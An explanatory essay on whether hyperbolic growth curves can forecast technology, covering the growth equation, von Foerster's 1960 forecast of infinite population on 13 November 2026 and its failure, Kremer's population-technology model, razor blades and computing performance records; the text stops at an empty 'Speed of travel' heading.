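# Should hyperbolic growth curves be used to forecast technology?

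## What a hyperbolic forecast claims

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as a power of the quantity's size, so the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. Exponential growth, such as compound interest, has a constant growth rate and stays finite on every date. Forecasters have fitted hyperbolic curves to world population, razor blades, computing and artificial intelligence (AI), and have used them to predict future dates. The best-known of these forecasts, made in 1960, was that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the population was past 8 billion when that day arrived. Whether such curves are useful for forecasting technology depends on what their equation requires, which is easiest to understand through the doubling time.

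### Four curves and their doubling times

A quantity's doubling time is the time it takes to become twice as large. Under linear growth, the quantity gains the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. At one unit a year, going from 1 to 2 takes one year, from 2 to 4 takes two, and from 4 to 8 takes four. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. A quantity growing continuously at 10% a year doubles about every 6.9 years, whatever its size.

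Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks by a constant factor with each doubling. Suppose the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the last. The doublings then take 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 years and so on, and their total never exceeds ten years. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a decade, so the quantity passes every finite value by the end of it.

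Super-exponential growth is the broader class, which includes any growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Not all of it reaches infinity on a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows this with doublings that take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but the total time they take grows without limit.

The logistic curve, or S-curve, rises almost exponentially at first, begins to slow at an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling, the highest value the quantity can reach. Its doubling time is nearly constant early on and then lengthens. In the standard version, the inflection point is at half the ceiling, so a quantity that has passed it cannot double again.

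### The growth equation

One equation covers the linear, exponential and hyperbolic cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity, dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. (Ord writes the exponent as r, which other papers use for a different quantity.) Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(p−1). With p = 0, the quantity gains k per unit of time regardless of its size, which is linear growth. Values of p between 0 and 1 give growth faster than linear and slower than exponential; p = 1/2, for example, gives a quadratic curve. With p = 1, the growth rate stays at k, which is exponential growth. With p above 1, there is a feedback in which the growth rate rises as A rises, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−1).

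To solve the equation for p = 1, put everything containing A on one side, so that dA/A = k dt, and integrate from the starting value A0 at time 0. This gives ln(A/A0) = kt, or

A(t) = A0 e^(kt)

with a doubling time of ln 2/k, about 0.69/k. For p = 2 the same steps start from dA/A² = k dt and lead to 1/A0 − 1/A = kt, or

A(t) = A0 / (1 − kA0t)

The denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(kA0), where the formula has no finite value. The reciprocal, 1/A, follows a straight line that starts at 1/A0 and falls by k every year until it reaches zero. Fitting this curve to data in effect means drawing a straight line through the reciprocals of the data and finding when it reaches zero.

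For other values of p above 1, the date comes from asking how long the whole climb takes. At level A, the curve needs a time of dA/(kA^p) to gain a further dA. Adding up these times from A0 to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/(kA^p), from A0 to ∞, = A0^(1−p) / ((p − 1)k)

This is the singularity date, counted from the moment when A equals A0. When p is greater than 1, the sum is finite because the curve spends so little time at high levels. When p is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit and no such date exists. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of AI research that speeds itself up, gives the same formula with ε in place of p − 1.

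The formula for the singularity date is simpler without k. If g is the growth rate at the start, which equals kA0^(p−1), then t* = 1/((p − 1)g). The date therefore depends only on how fast the quantity is growing now (g) and how strongly its growth responds to its size (p). It is very sensitive to p when p is near 1. At a starting growth rate of 10% a year, the singularity is 10 years away if p = 2, 20 years away if p = 1.5 and 100 years away if p = 1.1.

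The predicted date also depends on how the starting growth rate is calculated from a doubling time. Li and colleagues give an illustration, not a forecast, with p = 1.39 and a starting growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. The curve reaches infinity after 16.65 months. Because growth speeds up during the first doubling, that doubling takes only 3.94 months. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the starting rate must be lower, and the curve reaches infinity after 19 months.

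The logistic curve has one more term than the exponential, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. While A is small, the subtracted term hardly matters and the curve is close to exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops.

### A worked example

With A0 = 1, k = 0.1 a year and p = 2, the solution is A(t) = 1/(1 − 0.1t), and the singularity date is 10 years from the start. The table compares this curve with a straight line and an exponential that start with the same value and growth rate, 10% a year.

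| Years from start | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Growth rate on the hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% a year |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 20% a year |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 | 100% a year |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 | 1,000% a year |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

After five years the hyperbola is only about a fifth higher than the exponential. Nearly all of its growth comes in the final year, when it rises from 10 to 100 in 0.9 years and then from 100 to 1,000 in about 33 days. With p = 2, each doubling takes half the time remaining before t*. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) gives doubling times for the 1960 population curve of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The rule roughly reproduces these figures.

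The last stretch also requires a much stronger assumption than the earlier ones. The equation has to hold only while the quantity grows tenfold for it to reach 10 in nine years, but it has to hold at every size, however large, for the quantity to reach infinity in ten.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

A finite-time singularity is a point in finite time at which a model's quantity becomes infinite. It is a property of the equation. Subtracting a term that is tiny at first and large near some ceiling, as in the logistic equation, removes the singularity but leaves the lower part of the curve almost unchanged.

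A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change too fast for people to predict or control. An early use of the term dates from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating progress and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* sorts the later literature into nine meanings, including accelerating change, technology that improves itself, the emergence of machines more intelligent than people, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Only one of the nine, infinite progress in finite time, matches the mathematical term, and Sandberg finds that few people, if any, think it plausible. Another puts the singularity at the inflection point of an S-curve, where change begins to slow.

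A mathematical singularity and a technological singularity can each occur without the other. Sandberg describes a simple model in which machine intelligence starts far below the human level and improves at a constant rate, but crosses the narrow human range so quickly that it takes people by surprise. Ord notes that Ray Kurzweil, a futurist closely associated with the technological singularity, thought a mathematical one unlikely and preferred an equation whose curve stays finite at every date. Sandberg complains that the shared word leads people to dismiss the technological singularity as unphysical because they assume it must involve an infinite quantity.

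Writers who use equations with a singularity disagree about what t* means. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), a paper on hyperbolic curves in the history of life and society, reports that some researchers take the singularity as a sign that a finite system cannot sustain such growth and must slow down beforehand, while others take it as a sign of a coming transition. A working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, from which Li and colleagues take their equation, treats the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. Ord is not sure that anyone who models AI in this way expects an actual infinity. It is therefore fairer to read a hyperbolic forecast as a claim about the curve before t*. The claim, which is still strong and may be false, is that doubling times will keep shortening by about the same factor over some range of sizes.

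### Fitting a curve and deriving one

A forecaster can fit a hyperbola to past values by adjusting its constants until the curve passes close to them, then extend the curve beyond the last data point. This requires no explanation of why the quantity grew, and it produces a singularity date whether or not any feedback contributed to the growth.

The alternative is to derive the exponent from assumptions about causes. The economist Michael Kremer did this for population in 1993, and Sandberg sets out the steps. Kremer assumed that the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, since more people have more ideas and build on the technology they already have. He also assumed that output per person stays at subsistence level, so better technology increases the population but not income per person. The growth rate of population is then proportional to the growth rate of technology,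 and therefore to population itself. This gives dL/dt = cL², where L is population and c is a constant, which is the growth equation with p = 2. One can check the assumptions separately. If people stop turning extra output into extra children, the derivation fails, and there is no longer a reason to expect the curve to continue.

Recent models of AI progress also start from a mechanism. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes a feedback loop. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. AI systems that could do the same work would add the equivalent of millions more, because companies can copy them and run them in parallel. These systems would help to build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce again. However, new ideas tend to become harder to find, which works against this loop.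 In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback, from technology and from the extra income that pays for more research, outweighs those diminishing returns.

A derivation does not settle the matter either. Ord points out that raising A to a constant power is just one convenient way, among many, to write an equation in which growth speeds up, and that this choice can determine whether the curve has a singularity.

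### What the two sides dispute

Arguments about hyperbolic forecasts often mix three separate questions. The first is whether the equation is sound. The calculus is, but some economists have refused to use any exponent above 1. Sandberg quotes a paper on growth theory that rules out such exponents because "infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible". Sandberg replies that nobody should expect a highly simplified model to hold indefinitely, and that one with a singularity can still fit present and near-future growth.

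A hyperbolic forecast assumes that advances in a technology help produce further advances. AI systems that do AI research could provide this feedback. It is hard to think of a similar mechanism for razors, since an extra blade doesn't help engineers invent the next one.

A forecast also has to stay within the range where its equation holds. The same curve might predict the next tenfold increase well but be useless for the thousandfold increase after it, so a forecaster has to state the range as well as the curve.

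Those who reject the method hold that real technologies follow S-curves, so a hyperbola fitted to one of them is no guide to its future. Modis (2024) argues similarly against the idea of a runaway trend in technology in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*. Others, including Ord, would limit the method's use. They hold that a model can succeed within a limited domain, so a hyperbola may be useful where the feedback exists and until some limit takes over.

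## The forecast of infinite population on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) first published the population forecast in *Doomsday*, which appeared in the journal *Science* on 4 November 1960. They worked outside demography, in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, where Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian physicist, studied feedback in machines and living things. They wanted a general account of how populations grow, and chose humans as the test case because they had the most reliable long record of any population whose members communicate.

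### How they arrived at the date

Von Foerster and colleagues started from the gap between the birth rate and the death rate. If the gap stays constant, a population grows exponentially. If its members compete for limited food and space, the gap narrows as numbers rise and the population follows a logistic curve, as biologists had found with fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people can avoid this pattern because they can communicate and form coalitions. A population that cooperates fully resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition copes better with hazards, so the gap should widen as the population grows.

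They wrote the growth rate as aN^(1/k), where N is the population and a and k are constants. Multiplying by N gives

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

which is the growth equation with p = 1 + 1/k. Its solution is N = K/(t* − t)^k, where K is a third constant that combines the other two. The argument about coalitions gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so they left k for the data to determine.

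The data were 24 estimates of world population from published sources, running from the time of Christ almost to 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues discarded any estimate that seemed to be a copy of another. A least-squares fit gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009, which makes p about 2.01, and a singularity date of 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. The full formula, with t as the calendar year, is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

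The estimates differed from this curve by about 7% (root mean square). The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November. The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The margin of error ran from May 2021 to May 2032.

The forecast extrapolated far beyond the recorded population. On the curve fitted by von Foerster and colleagues, the population grew from about 95 million in the year 0 to about 2.7 billion in 1958, slightly less than five doublings. To reach infinity, it would have to double infinitely many more times in the next 69 years. Von Foerster and colleagues regarded the extrapolation as short because the date lay only 4% beyond the end of a record nearly two thousand years long.

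They also extended the curve into the past, for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, but puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, about eight times their figure for the age of the universe. They expected such inconsistencies, because the assumption that everyone can communicate is meaningless for the remote past. They therefore accepted that the equation had a lower limit, but they did not estimate an upper one.

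### What they meant seriously

The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population continuing to grow as it had over the previous two thousand years. TIME magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite, and that he used the equation to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble.

The paper contributed to a debate about birth control. Optimists expected food production to keep up with population, and pessimists expected hunger. Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists about food but drew a gloomier conclusion, that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level. In 1960 this meant roughly halving the birth rate, to an average of slightly more than two children per family.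 Measures already under discussion included heavy taxes on larger families.

Alongside its jokes, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" seriously forecast, "with considerable confidence", that technology would keep supporting the growing population for at least three more generations. That is about sixty years by the paper's count of 100 generations since the time of Christ. The population grew from 3 billion to 8 billion over that period, so this forecast has held up much better than the date for infinite population.

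Later accounts sometimes repeated the forecast without the joke. Press' *‘Doomsday’* (1966), a Reuters item in a New Zealand newspaper, reports that a scientist named Robert White-Stevens predicted "standing room only" on 13 November 2026, with a world population of 50 billion. The 1960 formula has no finite value on that day, so the 50 billion must have come from somewhere else.

### Letters, replies and the word "forecast"

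On 24 March 1961, *Science* printed the first letters, from Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), along with Hutton, Howland and Shinbrot. Von Foerster and colleagues replied in the same issue. The demographer Ansley Coale wrote "Population Density and Growth" in June, which also received a reply.

The dispute was largely between demographers and natural scientists. Demographers projected population from fertility and mortality, and generally assumed that it would become stable. The natural scientists also took into account people's ability to communicate and so enlarge the resources available to them, and they saw an unstable system. The two groups also disagreed about the proper use of data.

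Demographers' S-curve forecasts had no better record. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (Lehman and colleagues, 2021) describes how Raymond Pearl and others in the twentieth century assumed that human population followed a logistic curve, and predicted a series of ceilings for it. The population passed every one of them without pausing. In 1960, the hyperbolic curve therefore fitted past population growth better than the logistic curves did.

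The last reply, dated 13 April 1962, is titled *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*, according to Umpleby's bibliography, *Papers on World Population*. A projection works out what follows if certain rates or trends continue, while a forecast is a claim that they will. Official demographers often call their figures projections, which makes anyone who treats them as forecasts responsible for the result. The 1960 paper contains both. Its subtitle is a projection and is correct whatever the population actually does, since a population that kept to the fitted equation would become infinite in about 2027. The text also includes the statement that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which is worded as a forecast and so could turn out to be wrong.

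### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

For three decades the population ran ahead of the formula. The mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* in July 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) reports that the equation had stayed on track through 1973. Fowler's *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983) still used a law in which the yearly increase depends on the square of the population. Umpleby's check in *Science* in September 1987 was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts the population ahead even in 1994, about halfway between the forecast's publication and its doomsday date.

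The table below compares the 1960 formula, evaluated at the middle of each year, with later counts. Kremer collected the counts up to 1990 in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The 1997 count comes from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) and the 2023 count from Yakovenko, who used World Bank data. The last two columns give average yearly growth over the following decade.

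| Year | Population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Difference | Actual growth | Growth on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.52 | 2.45 | +3% | 1.82% | 1.39% |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 2.81 | +7% | 2.02% | 1.62% |
| 1970 | 3.69 | 3.31 | +12% | 1.86% | 1.93% |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 4.01 | +11% | 1.81% | 2.41% |
| 1990 | 5.33 | 5.10 | +5% | – | – |
| 1997 | 5.8 | 6.30 | −8% | – | – |
| 2023 | 8.06 | 53.8 | −85% | – | – |

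Population growth was fastest in the 1960s. By the 1970s it had fallen below the rate that the formula required, and the gap widened in the 1980s. The population stayed above the curve until the 1990s because it had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1987, nearly twenty years after growth had begun to slow, anyone who checked only the number of people would have seen no sign that the forecast was failing.

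The formula's predictions then very quickly rose above the actual population. On 13 November 2026, the population was a little over 8 billion, as Gibbs reported.

### Yakovenko's reanalysis

The 1960 paper fits a single hyperbola to two thousand years of population history. Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, went back to 10,000 BCE and found four phases. He plotted the reciprocal of population against time and looked for the straight line that marks a hyperbola with p = 2.

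From 10,000 to about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential and very slow, with the population multiplying by about 2.7 every 2,800 years. It then became super-exponential and stayed so until about 1700. For this phase Yakovenko takes the logistic equation and reverses the sign of its second term:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

T and C are constants. While the population is small, the first term dominates and growth is close to exponential, but once it is large, the second term dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic. The curve fitted to this phase reaches infinity in the year 3130.

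Around 1693 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. From 1700 to 2000 the data follow a second, steeper curve of the same kind, which is very nearly a pure hyperbola after 1800 and has its singularity in 2030. That date is well inside the 1960 forecast's margin of error, and Yakovenko takes it as confirming the original pattern for those three centuries only. He attributes the change of pace to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, citing the fact that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. This is fairly weak evidence, because two quantities that both climb steeply over the same period will correlate whatever the cause.

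The two separate curves cast doubt on the 1960 claim by von Foerster and colleagues that Charlemagne, given their equation and the evidence of his age, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Kremer's table, which uses later estimates of past population, allows a crude check. A straight line through the reciprocals of population for the years 1 and 1600 reaches zero in about 2325, almost 300 years after 2026. A line through the years 1 and 1800 reaches zero in about 2219. Other choices of years give other dates, but the date seems to have settled near 2027 only when the fit included the rapid growth of the last two or three centuries.

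The date also depends on the form of the curve. *Global population* (Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska, 2024) fits the period since about 1700 with an exponential function whose exponent contains the singularity, and obtains a date of about 2216.

After 2000 the reciprocals in Yakovenko's plot bend away from the straight line before reaching zero. He describes the bend with the formula

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

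where C is now the constant for the period after 1700. Long before 2030 the 32 makes hardly any difference and the curve is a hyperbola. Near 2030 it keeps the denominator above zero, so the infinity becomes a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, with a decline afterwards. Yakovenko's explanation is that a population cannot keep transforming itself on timescales much shorter than a human life. On his curve the growth time, which is the reciprocal of the growth rate, never falls below 64 years.

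The formula fits the size of the population well but not its growth rate. Its minimum growth time of 64 years means a maximum growth rate of about 1.6% a year, which it puts in 1998. In Kremer's table, growth was 2.0% a year in the 1960s, a growth time of 50 years, and slowed after that. The formula therefore puts the peak too low and about thirty years too late.

The predicted peak is doubtful too. The population in 2023 was 2% below that peak, and growth of 0.7% a year would have taken it past the peak by mid-2026. The United Nations' medium scenario puts the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko replies that the UN has been moving its date earlier, and that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. That is fair as a comment on history, but it is little help to a forecaster who needs a date.

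### Kremer's loop and the link that broke

Neither the 1960 fit nor Yakovenko's cutoff explains why births stopped keeping up. For that one needs a model with people's incomes in it. Kremer's model, which Sandberg summarises, has them, and its equations take only a few lines. (He uses A for technology and p for population; here they are B and L.)

With a fixed amount of land, output is BL^α, where α is less than 1. Each extra worker adds less than the one before, so income per person, BL^(α−1), falls as the population grows. People have more surviving children when income is above a subsistence level y0 and fewer when it is below. The population therefore settles where income equals y0:

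L = (B/y0)^(1/(1−α))

If landowners receive a third of output, then 1 − α is 1/3, and a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Kremer also assumes that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many others there are, so technology grows at the rate gL, where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

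growth rate of L = gL/(1−α)

and this is hyperbolic growth with p = 2.

That is close to the 2.01 that von Foerster and colleagues found by fitting, and the agreement is the best argument that their curve reflected a real process. The value of p depends on the assumptions. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the population growth rate rises as L^(2/3) and p falls to about 1.67. With capital in the model and a land share of 10%, p is 1.9. All these values are above 1, so the curve has a singularity in each case.

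Kremer also compared societies that had no possible contact with one another, because inventions cross the borders of modern countries. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire, but its people could use technology from everywhere. Among the isolated societies, those with larger populations at the start went on to have faster technological change and faster population growth. A curve fitted to world population could not have produced this result, so the result is separate support for the idea that larger populations speed up technological change.

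The simple model assumes that population adjusts to technology at once, but in reality population grows at a limited speed. When technology improves faster than the population can follow, income rises above subsistence and keeps rising. Kremer then adds an assumption that has good empirical support: at high incomes, people have fewer children as they become richer. In this version of the model, population growth speeds up for a long time and then slows.

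The link from output to births therefore broke. More people still meant more potential inventors, and better technology still raised output, but families stopped having more children as output rose. Demographers call the wider change, from high death and birth rates to low ones, the demographic transition. The hyperbola failed without famine or the crush that von Foerster and colleagues described. They had recommended smaller families, but expected that achieving them would take a peoplo-stat.

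Growth itself helped cause the break. The loop sped up until incomes rose, and higher incomes changed how many children people had. A formula that contains only population and date cannot account for this change.

### Was the mechanism real until 1960?

The blogger Scott Alexander puts the case for the mechanism most boldly. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the feedback from people to technology and back to people drove both population and the world economy for thousands of years. On his graphs the time the economy takes to double shrinks towards zero in the early twenty-first century, and then, around 1960, it stops shrinking. He concludes that the fall in birth rates cancelled an economic singularity along with the population one. Tractors replaced some of the missing workers, but "tractors can't invent things". (He adds that AI might repair the link by turning money into researchers.)

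The model in which people produce technology and technology produces people is Kremer's, though Alexander credits it to von Foerster. In von Foerster's 1960 paper, people communicate and form coalitions, and technology is somehow always adequate for the population.

Kremer's table allows a direct test of the mechanism. If the loop works as the simple model assumes, the growth rate divided by the population should stay constant. In percentage points of yearly growth per billion people, this ratio was 0.62 in the second half of the eighteenth century, 0.51 from 1900 to 1920 and 0.67 in the 1960s. That is a fairly narrow range for a period in which the population more than quadrupled, an impressive result for such a simple model. By the 1980s the ratio had fallen to 0.41, and from 1997 to 2023 it averaged about 0.22.

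The result is less consistent further back. The ratio was 0.33 both in the first two centuries CE and from 1850 to 1875, but it was zero or negative through the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, and zero again in the first half of the seventeenth century. Yakovenko's jump around 1700 is another difficulty, because it suggests that something besides the number of people changed the pace. Alexander labels his essay very speculative and says that the broader economic story depends on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye and setting aside many outliers. His graph of income per person leaves out the periods when income fell.

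So the feedback was probably a real tendency, though wars, plagues and new sources of energy often disrupted it. The year 1960 is about right for its end, if we judge by the population's growth rate. But Alexander goes too far in saying that population left its hyperbolic path in 1961, since the number of people did not drop below the curve until the 1990s.

The good fit did not indicate that any of this would happen. The margin of 5.5 years measured how widely the estimates scattered around the curve, assuming that the curve would continue. It did not include the chance that people would begin to have smaller families. Even when growth slowed, a forecaster in the 1970s had some reason to expect a recovery, because growth had also slowed in the middle of the nineteenth century and then recovered.

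Records of individual countries offered better evidence. Alexander finds that British growth had stopped following its own hyperbola by about 1900, because birth rates had already fallen. Von Foerster and colleagues used world totals to reduce the effect of local fluctuations and migration, but this also obscured the countries where rising income had first stopped leading to more births.

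## Hyperbolic curves fitted to single technologies

The 1960 population forecast used 24 data points, and a real feedback drove population growth for at least part of the period. Forecasts for single technologies have often had fewer data points and no feedback. The best-known example, a forecast about shaving, was meant as a joke.

### Razor blades

In March 2006, The Economist's *A Moore's law for razor blades?* plotted the number of blades on a razor against the date each new design came out. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.) The chart had five points, for razors with one to five blades. The two-blade razor came 70 years after King Gillette invented the safety razor, and the third, fourth and fifth blades followed much faster.

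The Economist admitted that five points were too few to identify the curve, and offered two candidates. On a power law, which steepens but stays finite on every date, razors would have 14 blades in 2100. On a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date, "blade hyperdrive" would arrive within a few years. The article gave no exact date, but a commenter on the blog Crooked Timber (2006) took the chart to mean that shaving as we know it would end by 2015. Improbable Research's *Infinitesimal razor blades* (2006) added that each blade would have to become thinner and thinner.

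On a hyperbola with p = 2, the time needed to go from N blades to N + 1 is proportional to 1/(N(N + 1)). If the step from one blade to two took 70 years, the step from five to six should take less than five years, and later steps even less. Twenty years have now passed, and Gillette's main razors still have five blades. The most on any widely sold razor seems to be seven, from the Korean manufacturer Dorco. The power law has done better. A steady climb from five blades in 2006 to 14 in 2100 would reach about seven in 2026, but this is weak evidence for the power law.

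The intervals between new blades had been shrinking, so the hyperbola was a fair description of the past. It failed as a forecast because adding a blade does not make the next one easier to add. If anything, the next one is harder. A Gillette spokeswoman told The Economist that every extra blade adds weight and size, so the company has to find thinner blades, closer spacing, special materials and new coatings. A radio commentary, *The High-Tech Razor* (2005), put the cost of developing an earlier Gillette razor at $750 million. For the five-bladed razor, The Independent's *The knives are out in the razor wars* (2006) reported a team of 100 and a cost of $1 billion. The two figures may not cover the same things, but they don't suggest that blades were becoming cheaper to add.

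Marketing better explains the burst of new blades, because it can speed up product launches for a few years without any tendency to keep speeding them up.

### Six records of computing performance

Information technology is a much more promising case, because the records are longer and computers help engineers design computers. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) uses six series from a database that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century.

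| Task | Performance measure | Cost measure | Successive technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing information | Storage per unit of volume | Storage per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transmitting information | Bandwidth | Bandwidth relative to cost and distance | Single cables, coaxial cables, optical cables |
| Processing information | Calculations per second | Calculations per second per dollar | Mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits |

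Each series contains only record-breaking points, meaning those that beat everything before them. Koh and Magee had treated all six trends as exponential. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of performance,

log y(t) = α + βt

where y is performance, t is the date, and α and β are constants. Nagy and colleagues checked how far the real points fell from these lines and found two problems. The trends were not straight, and neighbouring errors were related, so that a point above the line tended to have neighbours above it too. Treating such points as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

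They therefore fitted a more flexible curve and allowed for related errors:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The extra constant λ determines the curve's shape, which becomes an ordinary exponential as λ approaches zero. Differentiating the curve gives dy/dt = βy^(1−λ), the growth equation with p = 1 − λ, so growth is hyperbolic when λ is negative. In that case, the doubling time, calculated from the growth rate at each moment, falls by a constant 0.69 × |λ| years per year. If λ = −0.1, for example, it shrinks by about 25 days every year until it reaches zero at the singularity date t* = −(α + 1/λ)/β.

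In all six series λ was negative, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. This is good evidence against a constant doubling time over the whole period, but much weaker evidence for a hyperbola, as Nagy and colleagues showed by fitting two rival curves. One was Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially but performance stays finite at every date. The other was two exponentials joined at a break, whose date they estimated from the data.

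Nagy and colleagues compared the curves with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. The two joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, despite having one more constant. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. Nagy and colleagues considered all these differences too small to rank the curves. A separate test rejected the single exponential in favour of the two joined exponentials for every series.

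They were wary of using the joined pair for forecasting, since a forecaster who allows one change of trend has no reason to rule out another. But the pair is a natural way to describe the history. *What Next?* (1999) had already divided computing performance per dollar into three exponential periods. This measure doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with discrete electronics, and every year from 1985, when manufacturers could put very large numbers of transistors on one chip.

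The hyperbolas produced singularity dates, but Nagy and colleagues found the margins of error much too large for the dates to be meaningful. They also did not expect performance to become infinite. In *The singularity as a phase transition*, an extended abstract from the same year, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) called such singularities "possible, plausible" and said that people should take them seriously. They meant that the trend must change fundamentally before the date arrives. On this reading, a forecaster could use a well-established hyperbola to estimate the latest date at which the trend could end, but would learn very little from it about what comes next.

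An appendix to the 2011 paper also offers a possible mechanism that doesn't rely on feedback. It assumes that an innovation has many separate requirements and arrives when the last one is met. If there are enough requirements and they are sufficiently independent, the arrival time follows one of three standard probability distributions. With some further assumptions about cost, these lead to slower-than-exponential, exponential and hyperbolic growth. In the hyperbolic case, the innovation has a latest possible arrival date, which is the singularity. The theory allows hyperbolic growth but doesn't predict it, so Nagy and colleagues still had to estimate λ from the data, much as von Foerster and colleagues had to estimate k.

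### How the computing trends continued

Nagy and colleagues warned that a close fit to past data may not predict anything. If the trends were hyperbolic, doubling times should have kept shrinking after the data ended. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) followed several of the trends up to about 2014, partly by extending the same Koh and Magee data, and found mixed results.

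Inflation-adjusted computation per dollar was still growing exponentially. Hard drives had followed an exponential for about 30 years until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. Prices then rose for a time and stayed fairly flat afterwards. Processor clock speed, which is not one of the six series, stopped improving exponentially in 2004, although manufacturers kept increasing the number of transistors per chip by putting several processors on each.

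DRAM, the main working memory of a computer, contrasts most sharply with a hyperbola because its doubling times got longer. For about 20 years, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. From 1998 each doubling took two years, and the next took four, from 2006 to 2010. DRAM is a narrower category than any in the 2011 paper, so this does not refute the long-run acceleration, but anyone who had used the long-run curve to plan memory purchases would have been badly wrong.

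Studies of individual technologies have continued to find exponential growth. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a series of such studies from 1965 to 2016 and concludes that performance improves at a roughly constant yearly rate over the long term. It also finds that S-curves describe only short stretches of the performance records, which weakens the case for replacing every hyperbola with an S-curve.

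These findings and those of Nagy and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The constant rates are for single technologies, such as magnetic storage, while the 2011 series cover successive technologies. If each technology improves at a constant rate, but faster than the one before it, improvement across the combined series accelerates.

Some published rates fit this explanation. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), which reviews work by Magee and colleagues on 28 technologies, gives rates of 14.3% a year for transmitting information electrically and 65.1% for transmitting it optically. When optical cable replaces electrical, the doubling time falls from about five years to a little over one, even though neither technology's own growth rate rises. The explanation works less well for storage, where the rate was 31.9% a year for magnetic media and 27.1%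 for optical media.

If the acceleration comes from such replacements, it will continue only while engineers keep finding successors that improve even faster. A curve fitted to the combined record contains no information about whether they will.

### Speed of travel

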